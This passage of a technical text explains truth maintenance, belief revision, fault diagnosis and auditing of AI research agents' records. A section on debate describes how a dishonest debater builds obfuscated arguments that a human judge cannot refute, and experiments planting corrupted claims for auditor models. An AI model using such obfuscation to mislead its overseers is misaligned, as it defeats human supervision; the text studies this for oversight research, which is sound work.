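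Out-lists allow a reasoner to accept something because it has no evidence against it. A laboratory might accept a sensor reading with "the sensor is out of calibration" on the out-list. If it later accepts that the sensor is out of calibration, it retracts the reading and any conclusion that depended on it and has no other support. In classical logic, by contrast, adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

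A labelling assigns "in" or "out" to every node. It must agree with the justifications and give each accepted node well-founded support, which means that the accepted nodes can be ordered so that each has a valid justification whose in-list contains only earlier nodes. The system also selects one valid justification for each accepted node as its current support, so it doesn't have to recheck the whole record after every change.

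Suppose the reasoner in the example log retracts A. If no justification has an out-list, the update works like this:

1. Mark A as out.
2. Find every node whose current support runs through A, and treat it as undecided. If R4's current support is R1, the undecided nodes are R1, R2, R4 and R5.
3. Accept any undecided node that has a justification from nodes already accepted. R4 has one from D, so it comes back in, with D as its current support.
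4. Repeat step 3 until nothing changes, then mark the remaining undecided nodes as out. These are R1, R2 and R5.

R3 keeps its status throughout because its support doesn't involve A. If R4's current support had been D from the start, the system wouldn't have needed to re-examine R4 either.

The nodes that go out keep their justifications. If A turns out to have been right, the system marks it as in again and restores R1, R2 and R5 without repeating any inference. This could matter a great deal when an inference took a week of computing.

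### Results that support only each other

Step 2 suspends R4, even though the system later accepts it again, because results can support each other. It would be quicker to check each affected node for another valid justification and keep the node if it has one, but that method fails in such cases.

Suppose an agent proves R6 from A, and then proves that R6 and R7 are equivalent. The record now contains a justification for R7 from R6, and another for R6 from R7. If the agent then retracts A, the quick method keeps R6 because R7 supports it, and R7 because R6 supports it. Both stay in the record with no outside support, along with everything the agent built on them. Running the quick method again would not remove them.

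Well-founded support rules this out, because neither R6 nor R7 can come first in the required order. In the four-step procedure, both become undecided, then go out because neither has a justification from an accepted node. The proof that they are equivalent is unaffected. If the agent later proves R7 without using A, R6 comes back too.

Research agents could easily create such loops by accident, for example by writing a summary that cites a result and later citing the summary as evidence for that result. A similar problem occurs in memory management, where a program that deletes only objects nothing else refers to will never delete two objects that refer to each other. De Kleer compares removing a justification to garbage collection, the process of finding memory that a program no longer uses.

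### Repairing a contradiction

When O contradicts R2, the problem solver adds a contradiction node with R2 and O on its in-list. Suppose the reasoner has entered A, B, C, D and O as claims it may have to give up, each with a node such as "A is faulty" on its out-list. R2 and O are both in, so the contradiction node is in too, and the system has to change that node to out.

The system traces the support for the contradiction node back to A, B, C and O. It does not consider retracting D, which is not among them. It then picks one of the four, say A, and adds a justification for "A is faulty" with B, C and O on the in-list. "A is faulty" comes in and A goes out, and then R1, R2 and R5 go out too.

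The system can undo the rejection of A because that rejection has its own justification. If O turns out to be a misreading, the reasoner retracts it, "A is faulty" loses its support, and A returns along with all the lost results. If C turns out to be false, A and R1 return but R2 and R5 do not. This is what should happen, since without C nothing conflicts with A. The outcome depends on the stored reasons, whereas in the methods for repeated AGM revision it depended on how earlier inputs had rearranged the reasoner's beliefs.

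The system also has drawbacks. It keeps a single consistent state, so the reasoner can't compare the record without A to the record without C. De Kleer also objects that the system goes too far in avoiding contradictions. If two claims conflict, the reasoner should avoid combining them, but it may still have good reason to explore the consequences of each. The system puts one of them out and stops work on it. A repair can also lead to new contradictions, so a claim may go in and out many times before the system settles.

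### Storing the premises behind each result

The assumption-based TMS (ATMS), de Kleer's alternative, doesn't maintain a single accepted state. Instead, it stores with each claim the combinations of premises that are enough to derive it. De Kleer calls a premise that the reasoner may give up an assumption, and the ATMS has four main concepts:

- An environment is a set of assumptions.
- A nogood is an environment from which a contradiction follows.
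- A context is a consistent environment together with everything that follows from it.
- The label of a claim is a list of environments, each of which is enough to derive the claim.

A label must be consistent, sound, complete and minimal with respect to the justifications received so far. It is consistent if it contains no nogoods, and sound if the claim follows from each environment listed. It is complete if every consistent environment from which the claim follows contains one on the list, and minimal if no environment on the list contains another.

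To label a new conclusion, the ATMS takes one environment from the label of each claim used to derive it, and merges them. It does this for every possible combination, and then deletes any result that contains a nogood or another result. In de Kleer's example, with the assumptions renumbered 1 to 5, a program infers y = 0 from two equations:

- "x + y = 1" has the label {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4}.
- "x = 1" has the label {1, 3}, {4, 5}.
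- {1, 2, 5} is a nogood.

The four mergers are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. The ATMS drops {1, 2, 4, 5} because it contains the nogood, and {1, 2, 3, 4} because it contains {1, 2, 3}. The label of "y = 0" is therefore {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4, 5}.

When a claim's label changes, the ATMS updates the labels of the claims derived from it, and continues until no label changes. When it derives a contradiction, it adds the environments responsible to its list of nogoods, then removes every environment that is or contains a nogood from all labels.

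In the example log, R5 comes from R2 and R3, so the ATMS merges {A, B, C} with {B, D} to get {A, B, C, D}. O and R2 together yield a contradiction, so {A, B, C, O} becomes a nogood. The five assumptions form 32 environments, and only two contain the nogood.

| Result | Label | Label if O is beyond doubt | Label if A is rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | {A, B} | {A, B} | none |
| R2 | {A, B, C} | none | none |
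| R3 | {B, D} | {B, D} | {B, D} |
| R4 | {A, B}, {D} | {A, B}, {D} | {D} |
| R5 | {A, B, C, D} | none | none |

In the third column, the reasoner treats O as certain rather than as an assumption, so the nogood shrinks to {A, B, C}. R2 and R5 then no longer follow from any consistent environment. R5 loses its label even though there is no evidence against it. This carries the warning about R2 over to R5, which Belnap's four values did not do. R1 keeps its label because A and B may both be true if C is false.

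If the reasoner's base consists of its premises and the derivation steps are fixed, the environments in a claim's label are its kernels in Hansson's sense, as far as the justifications capture everything that follows. Almeida and Casals regard truth maintenance as perhaps the most direct link between early programs and AGM theory, because it anticipated both kernel contraction and belief bases.

#### Two ways to retract A

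The reasoner can retract A provisionally by moving to the environment {B, C, D, O}. A result holds there if at least one environment in its label is a subset of {B, C, D, O}. R3 and R4 hold because {B, D} and {D} are subsets. R1, R2 and R5 do not hold, because every environment in their labels contains A. The ATMS doesn't have to change any labels, so the reasoner can then move to {A, B, D, O} to see which results would hold if it gave up C instead.

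To reject A permanently, the reasoner records {A} as a nogood. The ATMS then removes A from every label, as in the table's last column, and deletes the nogood {A, B, C, O}, which is now redundant. If A is later reinstated, the ATMS must recover the deleted nogood and may have to recompute every label in the record. So while the reasoner is still looking for the fault, it should change environments without changing the nogoods.

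In an ATMS, a reasoner can also record a derivation step as a premise so that it can give the step up later. Let S stand for "the step from R1 and C to R2 is valid". R2's label becomes {A, B, C, S}, R5's becomes {A, B, C, D, S}, and the conflict with O becomes {A, B, C, S, O}. If the step contains a sign error, the reasoner gives up S and keeps all its other premises. De Kleer considers this the only reasonable way to retract a justification, because deleting one directly can undo nogoods that depended on it. Adding an assumption for each important step seems well worth the extra entry for an agent whose proofs and code may contain mistakes.

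### The same idea in databases

Database researchers faced a similar problem with stored views. A view is a table that a database computes from other tables, and a stored view is a saved copy of it. When someone deletes a row from one of the original tables, the database has to work out which rows to remove from the stored view.

Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen introduced provenance polynomials in 2007 to record how a database obtained each row. Every original row gets a variable. Multiplication means a derivation used two inputs together, and addition means either of two derivations is enough. Deleting an original row means setting its variable to 0. The same algebra works on the example log, with a variable for each premise.

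| Result | Polynomial | With A = 0 | Checks behind the best derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | AB | 0 | 1 |
| R2 | ABC | 0 | 1 |
| R3 | BD | BD | 2 |
| R4 | AB + D | D | 2 |
| R5 | AB²CD | 0 | 1 |

R4 still holds without A because AB + D becomes D. The B² in R5 shows that its derivation used B twice, once through R2 and once through R3. An ATMS label omits both this repetition and redundant derivations. For example, a further proof of R4 from both A and D would add the term AD to the polynomial but leave the label unchanged.

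The polynomials can also be used to measure how well each result has been checked. Replacing multiplication with "take the smaller" and addition with "take the larger" gives the number of checks passed by the least-checked premise in the result's best-checked derivation. The table's last column shows these scores, assuming that A has passed one independent check, B three, and C and D two each. R4 scores 2 because of its derivation from D, while R5 scores 1. A research system could use these scores to decide which results to recheck first, without ranking all its beliefs.

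A finite polynomial can't list every derivation when derivations are circular. R6 and R7 are equivalent, so a proof can go round the loop between them any number of times before it ends at A, which gives infinitely many derivations. ATMS labels avoid this problem. If R6 has the label {A}, that label passes to R7 and back to R6, where it adds nothing new, so the updating stops. If neither result has outside support, both labels stay empty.

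#### Delete and rederive

Ashish Gupta, Inderpal Singh Mumick and V. S. Subrahmanian published the delete-and-rederive algorithm for stored views in 1993. When a row disappears from the original tables, the algorithm does the following:

1. It deletes every row of the view that has any derivation from the missing row, even if the row also has other derivations.
2. It puts back each deleted row that it can still derive from what is left.
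3. It uses the restored rows to derive others, until nothing more comes back.

Retracting A from the example log deletes R1, R2, R4 and R5 and then restores R4 from D. The algorithm also deletes both R6 and R7 before it tries to restore either, so they can't support each other. For views without circular definitions, the same 1993 paper describes a simpler method that counts each row's derivations and deletes the row when the count reaches zero. With circular definitions, a row's count could stay above zero because it includes a derivation that depends on the row itself.

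Delete-and-rederive can do a lot of unnecessary work. If 1,000 results each have one derivation from A and another that doesn't use A, the algorithm deletes all 1,000 when A is retracted and then restores them. Doyle's system would re-examine only the results whose current support depended on A.

This is practical for a database because it can rerun its rules quickly and get the same answer every time. An agent usually can't, because its "rule" may have been a long experiment or a chain of reasoning by a language model, and a second attempt may come out differently. An agent can still follow the algorithm's order, first suspending everything that depended on the retracted result and then restoring what has other support, but it should restore results from stored justifications rather than by repeating the work.

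### What the bookkeeping costs

Without out-lists, there is exactly one well-founded labelling, and a program can find it in time roughly proportional to the total length of the justifications. For a million results with five premises each, the program has about five million links to follow, which is little work for a modern computer.

Out-lists can make the problem much harder. Suppose p's only justification has p itself on the out-list. If p is out, the justification is valid and p should be in, but if p is in, the justification is invalid and p should be out. No labelling works, and a program that keeps relabelling p may never stop. Now suppose p's only justification has q on its out-list, and q's has p. There are two acceptable labellings, one with p in and one with q in, and the record gives no reason to prefer either.

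Charles Elkan proved in 1990 that deciding whether a well-founded labelling exists is NP-complete when justifications can depend on the absence of beliefs. A proposed labelling is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Repairs can produce the hard cases. If the reasoner rejects A in one repair because it accepts B, and rejects B in another because it accepts A, the record contains a loop like the one between p and q.

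A designer can avoid the difficulty by forbidding chains of justifications that lead from a claim back to itself through an out-list. The record then has exactly one well-founded labelling, which is easy to compute. For example, "Accept this reading unless the sensor is out of calibration" is allowed as long as the judgment about the sensor doesn't depend on the reading. The restriction excludes some automatic repairs, but the reasoner could record those as explicit decisions with dates and reasons.

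The drawback of the ATMS is that its labels can grow exponentially. The theorem with 20 lemmas and about a million kernels would have about a million environments in its label, although its justifications would take only 41 lines, two for each lemma and one for the theorem.

De Kleer argues that such cases are rare, and that an ATMS is practical even with 1,000 assumptions. There are 2^1000 possible environments, but the program constructs only those needed for some derivation, and small nogoods exclude most of the rest at once. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of problem. In circuit analysis, many combinations of guesses contradict each other, which keeps labels short. A mature research record should have few contradictions and, with luck, several independent derivations of its important results. Labels grow under these conditions, and on harder problems they grew combinatorially,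 which led to designs that compress them.

An ATMS also suits tasks that require all the solutions, while Doyle's approach suits tasks that require only one. A research agent mostly needs a single working record, and needs to compare alternatives only when something goes wrong. It is probably best to store justifications for everything and compute labels only for claims in dispute. De Kleer mentions the similar idea of updating a label only when somebody examines the claim, though he had not tried it. The program would still have to keep the labels of contradictions up to date, or it would miss some nogoods.

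### From justifications to an entrenchment ordering

Dixon and Foo (1993), in *Connections Between the ATMS and AGM Belief Revision*, encode the ATMS's justifications as an entrenchment ordering. With the right ordering, AGM expansion and contraction produce the same context changes as the ATMS.

In the example log, such an ordering must make the reasoner drop R1 and keep R4 when it gives up A. AGM contraction keeps another belief q if "A or q" is more entrenched than A. R1 depends on A, so "A or R1" must be no more entrenched than A. R4 has separate support from D, so "A or R4" must be more entrenched than A. Anyone who has the justifications can work out both rankings mechanically, but a person would find it very hard to rank "A or R1" directly.

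The ordering must also change when the record changes. At first, "D or R4" must be more entrenched than D, because A and B would still support R4 if D were given up. Once the reasoner has given up A, R4 depends on D alone, and "D or R4" must become only as entrenched as D. This change follows from the justifications but not from AGM theory.

This correspondence is a strong reason to store justifications even if one prefers AGM theory, because they yield an ordering that treats dependent conclusions correctly. That ordering is not complete enough for revision, however, since justifications determine which results should be retracted along with A but not whether A deserves more trust than B.

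### What a TMS cannot retract

A TMS follows only the dependencies that the problem solver reported. If the agent used B and D to derive R3 but recorded only D, R3 stays in the record when the agent retracts B, and the TMS cannot detect the omission.

Recording too much is also harmful. A cautious agent might list all 50 notes in its context as support for a conclusion that used only three of them. If each note independently has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one listed note is false is about 39%, compared with about 3% for the three it used. As errors were discovered, the agent would suspend roughly 13 times as many conclusions as it should, and it or its operators would soon have a reason to ignore the TMS.

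The system also depends on recognising when two entries make the same claim. De Kleer warns that many of the system's advantages disappear unless the problem solver gives identical claims the same node. This was fairly easy when claims were equations in a fixed notation, but a language model may store "the bound is at most 12" in one session and "we showed that 12 suffices" in the next. If these become separate nodes, retracting one leaves the other in place, and a contradiction found with one may never be linked to the other.

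A TMS also does not restore work that the agent never did. In one of de Kleer's examples, a program computes one large factorial, runs into a contradiction, and stops before computing another. When it returns to the assumptions behind the calculation, without the one that caused the contradiction, it recovers the stored factorial at once but still has to discover that it never computed the other. Similarly, if a research agent abandoned a line of work because of R2 and later retracts R2, it needs to find out which experiments it skipped.

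Part of the remedy is to record decisions as well as findings. Doyle pointed out that the same records can support mental structures other than beliefs. The agent could store "do not pursue method M" as a node with R2 as its justification. Retracting R2 would then mark that decision "out" and reopen the question of whether to pursue M. This works only for decisions the agent knows it made. If the agent never thought of method M because R2 was in its context, it has no decision to record.

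Finally, a TMS cannot determine by itself which premise is false. In the example log, it can narrow the candidates to four, which helps considerably in a record with thousands of entries, and it can work out what would follow from giving up any of them. But the nogood does not distinguish among the four. If the system gives up the wrong one, it will retract the sound results that depended on it and keep using the false premise.

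## Finding which premise is at fault

A prediction usually follows from several premises together, so when it fails, it shows that at least one of them is false, but not which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued in 1906 that an experiment can never refute a single hypothesis in isolation. In the example log, the conflict with O shows only that A, B, C and O are not all true.

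Nineteenth-century astronomers met this problem twice. Uranus was not where Newton's laws and the known planets implied it should be. The list of planets was incomplete, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also departed from prediction, so Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, proposed another unseen planet. There was none, and the fault lay in Newton's theory of gravity. The two failures had the same logical form, so only further evidence could show which premise was wrong in each case.

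Engineers who repair machines have the same difficulty, and they have worked out how to list the possible faults and choose what to test next. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) points out that an engineer assumes the design is correct and looks for faulty parts, whereas a scientist whose observations conflict with a theory looks for the error in the theory. The paper's method works for both, and the possible faults can include steps in an inference.

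### Listing the possible repairs

The standard theory comes from Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*. It starts with a set S of suspects, a description SD of how the system behaves when its parts are sound, and a set OBS of observations. For each suspect c, AB(c) means that c is faulty ("abnormal"). A diagnosis is a set Δ of suspects for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c ∈ Δ} ∪ {¬AB(c) : c ∈ S − Δ}

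is consistent, provided that no smaller set within Δ would also do. In other words, blaming everything in Δ and trusting everything else removes the contradiction, and Δ blames nothing unnecessarily. For a research record, the suspects are premises, and SD contains the derivation steps along with statements such as "if A is not faulty, then A is true".

A conflict, or nogood in an ATMS, is a set of suspects that cannot all be sound. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict. Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets, those that stop being hitting sets if any member is removed.

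With the single conflict {A, B, C, O}, the minimal hitting sets are {A}, {B}, {C} and {O}. If a new observation that the reasoner fully trusts contradicts R3, then {B, D} is a second conflict, because R3 follows from B and D. This changes the minimal hitting sets.

| Give up | Results that still stand |
|---|---|
| B | R4 |
| A and D | none |
| C and D | R1, R4 |
| O and D | R1, R2, R4 |

B is now the only premise that could explain both conflicts by itself. Kernel contraction would also let the reasoner give up both A and B, but that is not a minimal repair.

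Reiter's algorithm finds these repairs by growing a tree, starting with any conflict, say {B, D}, and making a branch for each member. On the B branch, it uses a theorem prover to look for a conflict that does not contain B. There is none, so {B} is a diagnosis. On the D branch, the prover returns {A, B, C, O}, and the algorithm branches again on each member. This gives the diagnoses {A, D}, {C, D} and {O, D}. The algorithm discards {B, D} because {B} is already a diagnosis.

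The algorithm finds single faults before double ones, so a reasoner can stop once it reaches the largest number of simultaneous faults it considers plausible. It also doesn't need every conflict, and in Reiter's example of a five-part circuit that adds binary digits, it computes only two of the 12 conflicts. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later showed that the published version can miss some diagnoses, and supplied a corrected algorithm with a proof.

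As with maximal consistent subsets, the number of minimal repairs can grow exponentially with the number of conflicts. A minimal repair may also be improbable. Two faults can be more probable than one even when they are independent, although Reiter notes that people usually prefer single faults because they expect parts to fail independently. If B has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and A and D have a 10% chance each, then A and D both being wrong is about 12 times as probable as only B being wrong. It would be more probable still if A and D came from the same faulty instrument.

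### Choosing the next check

De Kleer and Williams use probabilities to decide what to test. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the candidate explanations, where p is the probability of each. With base-2 logarithms, a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The best test is the one that leaves the lowest entropy on average.

If every explanation predicts a definite result for the check, the expected drop in entropy equals the entropy of the result, so the most informative check is the one whose result is hardest to predict. If explanations with total probability u make no prediction, and the check has m possible results, the expected drop is the entropy of the result minus u log m.

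Suppose the reasoner in the example log trusts O and assumes that exactly one premise is wrong. Before the conflict, it put the chance of error at 10% for A, 2% for B and 5% for C. The chance that only A is wrong is 0.10 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.0931. For B it is 0.0171, and for C it is 0.0441. Dividing each figure by the sum of all three gives about 60% for A, 11% for B and 29% for C.

| Claim to check | Chance that it is false | Expected information |
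|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| R1 | 71% | 0.86 bits |
| C | 29% | 0.86 bits |
| B | 11% | 0.50 bits |

R1 is false if A or B is at fault and true if C is, so checking R1 is as informative as checking C. The reasoner has to test R1 directly, because deriving it again from A and B would repeat any mistake in them.

If all checks take the same effort, as de Kleer and Williams assume, the reasoner should start with A. Unequal effort can reverse this. Suppose testing any premise takes three days, while testing R1 takes one. Starting with A takes three days, plus one more to test R1 in the 40% of cases where A is sound, for an average of 3.4 days. Starting with R1 takes one day, plus three more to test A in the 71% of cases where R1 is false, for an average of 3.1 days.

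Ranking checks by bits per day doesn't always find the faulty premise soonest. If testing a premise takes a day and a half, R1 yields 0.86 bits per day and A yields 0.65, but starting with A finds the faulty premise in 1.9 days, compared with 2.1 for R1. De Kleer and Williams also look only one check ahead, because working out the best whole sequence takes too much computation.

The reliability of a check also matters. The method rules out an explanation as soon as a measurement contradicts it, which is reasonable when the measurement comes from a good voltmeter but not when it is a language model's opinion. If the test of A is wrong 10% of the time, its expected information falls from 0.97 bits to 0.51, well below that of a reliable test of R1.

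Assuming exactly one fault does little harm with a single conflict, because at these error rates, when at least one of A, B and C is wrong, exactly one is wrong about 95% of the time. After the second conflict, though, the assumption would make the reasoner certain that B is wrong. Without it, and with a 5% prior chance of error for D, the probability that B is wrong rises from 12% to 74%. B was initially the most trusted premise and is now the most likely to be wrong. De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping once one explanation reaches a threshold such as 90%, and setting the threshold higher if a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. Since 74% is below that threshold, the reasoner should still test B before giving it up.

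The weakest part of this method for an AI system is probably its assumption that faults are independent. De Kleer and Williams say they could drop this assumption, but only with a great deal of data on which faults occur together. A record whose entries came from one model probably has many related errors, and few systems keep the history needed to estimate how closely those errors are related.

### Searching a long derivation

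The fault may lie somewhere in a derivation with thousands of steps. Ehud Shapiro developed a way to search for it in a 1982 doctoral thesis, published as *Algorithmic program debugging* (1983). The method was for computer programs, where each procedure uses the results of others, but it also applies to derivations. It works as follows:

1. Start with a result known to be wrong and the tree of everything behind it.
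2. Find the intermediate result whose own part of the tree is closest to half of the whole.
3. Ask someone who knows, called the oracle, whether that result is correct.
4. If it is wrong, search only its part of the tree. If it is correct, discard that part and search the rest.
5. Stop at a wrong result whose inputs are all correct. The fault is in the step that produced it or, if it has no inputs, in the premise itself.

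Suppose an experiment shows that R5 is false. The tree behind R5 has nine entries, counting B twice, and five of them are in R2's part. The first question is about R2. The oracle answers that R2 is wrong, so the search drops R3 and everything behind it. The second question is about R1, which is correct. The fault must then be in C or in the step from R1 and C to R2, and a third question, about C, settles which.

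In a chain of 1,000 steps, this takes about ten questions, and in a chain of a million, about 20. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, as long as no step uses too many earlier results. If a single step uses 1,000 premises, the search may need to check nearly all of them. De Kleer and Williams's rule also picks the midpoint when all the parts in a chain are equally reliable, but if one part is more likely to be faulty, it picks a point closer to that part.

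The search finds a mistake that explains the failure, but not every mistake in the derivation. If R1 happens to be true even though A is false, the oracle will call R1 correct and the search will discard A without examining it. The reasoner should therefore not treat a statement as verified just because the search discarded it.

The method also relies heavily on the oracle. A programmer usually knows what a procedure was meant to return, but a researcher may not know whether an intermediate result is true, and may have done the derivation to find out. The risk of a mistake also grows with each answer, reaching about 40% after ten answers if each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The reasoner can catch some of these mistakes because the search ends at a single step, which it can examine closely. If that step is valid, at least one of the oracle's answers was wrong.

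### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

Sometimes no oracle is available. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe this problem in experiments on debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two debaters defend opposite answers, and a human judge examines only a small part of the argument. The hope was that an honest debater could always direct the judge to the flaw in a false argument. But in the experiments, which used human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

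Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is a very large number that has prime factors but is extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater picks a value X and argues that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has none at all. The honest debater can prove that the number has factors, so knows that at least one of the two claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. They did not expect this case to fool a judge, because the false argument looks so different from the true one. They were more worried about physics questions. For every one they studied, they could build false arguments that looked like honest ones.

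To build such an argument, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes the subclaim, shows that it supports the answer, and then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, the argument contains enough false assumptions to support almost anything, but each one looks plausible. Shapiro's search fails on this kind of argument because nobody can answer the questions the search depends on. In the physics examples, it was unclear at every early branch which half contained the mistake.

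Checking steps at random doesn't help much either. If one of 10,000 steps is wrong, a random check of 100 steps has a 1% chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that an argument can be trusted only if it is short enough for such a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would overturn it. If overturning the conclusion took 500 bad steps, the same 100 checks would find at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

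They offer examples but do not measure how often the problem arises. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect it. An AI system may solve a problem in a few steps that it can judge on its own, while the version a person could check is far too long to write out.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied in 2025 with a new set of rules, prover-estimator debate. The prover divides a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it no longer has to find the flaw. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the flaw is can't show that those probabilities are wrong. Brown-Cohen and his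 colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent if the argument is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion.

This is an advance against dishonest arguments, but the stability condition excludes many honest ones. Suppose a correct proof has 10,000 steps and needs all of them. If the estimator gives each step an independent probability of 99.99% instead of 100%, the probability of the conclusion falls to 37%. The new rules therefore do not guarantee that such a proof will win. Writing the proof in a formal language avoids this problem because a program can then check every step, leaving only the premises and definitions in doubt.

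A research agent can have this problem without a dishonest opponent, for example if it finds a solid counterexample to the conclusion of a long informal proof. It can retract the conclusion without knowing where the mistake is. The intermediate results are harder to deal with, because other work may use them. If the proof has 10,000 steps and one mistake, which is equally likely to be in any of them, a lemma that rests on 20 steps has a 0.2% chance of being affected, while one that rests on 5,000 has a 50% chance. It seems sensible to keep using the first lemma and suspend the second.

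### How much a good record helps

The search for a fault often begins when someone asks whether a stored claim matches the work behind it. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) measured how much the form of the record affects the answer. DiscoveryAgent is a research system that keeps a version history of its code and, after every query, saves a checkpoint containing the query, its result and the state of the agents. The experiment compared its record with those of Kosmos, another automated research system, and an ordinary coding agent. All three had built programs to classify stars whose brightness varies.

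Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each system's final report and corrupted 25 of them, for example by changing a number, exaggerating an effect or deleting a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. Three models of different strengths, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, then tried to identify the corrupted claims using the system's own record. They were scored by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged claims that were corrupted with the share of corrupted claims that were flagged.

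Sol, the strongest auditor, scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's record, and the two weaker models came close. All three scored lower with the other systems' records, and the weaker models' scores dropped the most. When Sol had only the report, it scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent.

An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so given its low scores without a record, Sol must have left most of the corrupted claims unflagged. It could also answer "uncertain", which counted as a miss but is often the right answer when there is no evidence. Sol therefore needed the record to identify the corrupted claims, but it may not have believed the ones it missed.

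The errors that auditors missed suggest why the form of the record matters. In the Kosmos report, a coverage figure was changed from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six audits caught the error, because the relevant summary just pointed to another file with the true value. In the coding agent's report, Queen and colleagues deleted a warning that the same data was used both to choose and to evaluate the model. All three auditors missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. This fits the argument in *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) that logs of an agent's actions show what it ran but not which evidence supports which claim.

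The three systems did different work and made different claims, as well as keeping different forms of record, so the comparison can't show how much the form alone mattered. Queen and colleagues checked whether DiscoveryAgent's corrupted claims were easier to spot, and DiscoveryAgent kept its advantage after they adjusted for difficulty. But they built DiscoveryAgent themselves, and all the records came from one task.

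A smaller study tested whether an auditor helps people find errors. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to check an AI-written paper with 36 planted mistakes. The four who could question an audit agent with access to the full record found an average of 3.5 planted mistakes each, only about a tenth of the total. The other four, who had only the paper and the code, found one between them. The difference is large for such a small sample, but the second group was also barred from using AI tools, so the study doesn't separate the value of the record from the value of AI help.

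In both experiments the planted errors were in the report, which was judged against the record. If the record contains a false premise, a report that repeats that premise accurately will pass. Rasheed and colleagues make a similar point about AI reviewers, which often work from the same evidence as the writer and so confirm that a paper is consistent without noticing that an earlier step was wrong.

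Auditing can sometimes find such mistakes too. In a genetics project, an audit found that DiscoveryAgent had grouped genes as evolutionary relatives whenever their names began with the same letters, which undermined that round's conclusion. The record showed how the agent had formed the groups, but recognising the mistake took some knowledge of biology.

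## Experiments on how a model's errors carry into its later output

A false claim stays in the record until somebody finds it, and a language model may read it whenever it works on something related. The model may then use the claim as a premise, which is the kind of dependence a TMS can record. The claim may also affect the model's work just by being in its context, the text the model processes as it writes. Experimenters can measure both effects by changing the context and comparing what the model writes next.

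### Errors that make other errors more likely

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a long task made up of very easy steps. The model gets a list that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

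The formula for independent errors applies only if the error rate stays constant, but the model's error rate rose during the task. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that earlier mistakes would not lower the score just by carrying over.

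Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of earlier mistakes rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Long contexts also reduce accuracy when they contain no mistakes. Very large models (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) had almost overcome that problem, but they still got worse when their history contained errors. One possible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so a series of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, so size would not help. The experiment does not test this explanation directly.

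The repair methods in earlier sections have trouble with self-conditioning because the later error need not follow logically from the earlier one. Suppose a false R1 in the context makes the model more likely to make a mistake when it derives R3 from B and D. No justification links R1 to R3, so a TMS that retracts R1 will leave R3 in place.

Reasoning before answering made a large difference. With their thinking mode on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when none was. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards may have taught these models to aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations, and that each turn may be more independent because the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have avoided the errors by not consulting those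 answers. A research agent often has to consult its earlier results, so it may not have the same protection.

Simpler remedies helped less. Gemma3 models still showed the effect when prompted to reason step by step. Asking models to recheck the total each turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the context. Rechecking gained the Qwen3 thinking models almost nothing and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors.

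Trimming the conversation to its most recent turns improved accuracy here because the latest total is the only earlier result the model needs. In the example log, however, an agent that could see only its latest result could not derive R5, which needs both R2 and R3. Trimming also makes errors harder to repair, because if the latest total is wrong, the model can no longer see the earlier words it needs to recompute the total.

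The task leaves out most of what agents do, such as choosing between actions. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated logs of failed runs on three agent tests, and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. The logs include no matching runs without the early mistakes, so it is unclear from them whether the early mistakes caused the later ones.

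### A wrong value carried forward

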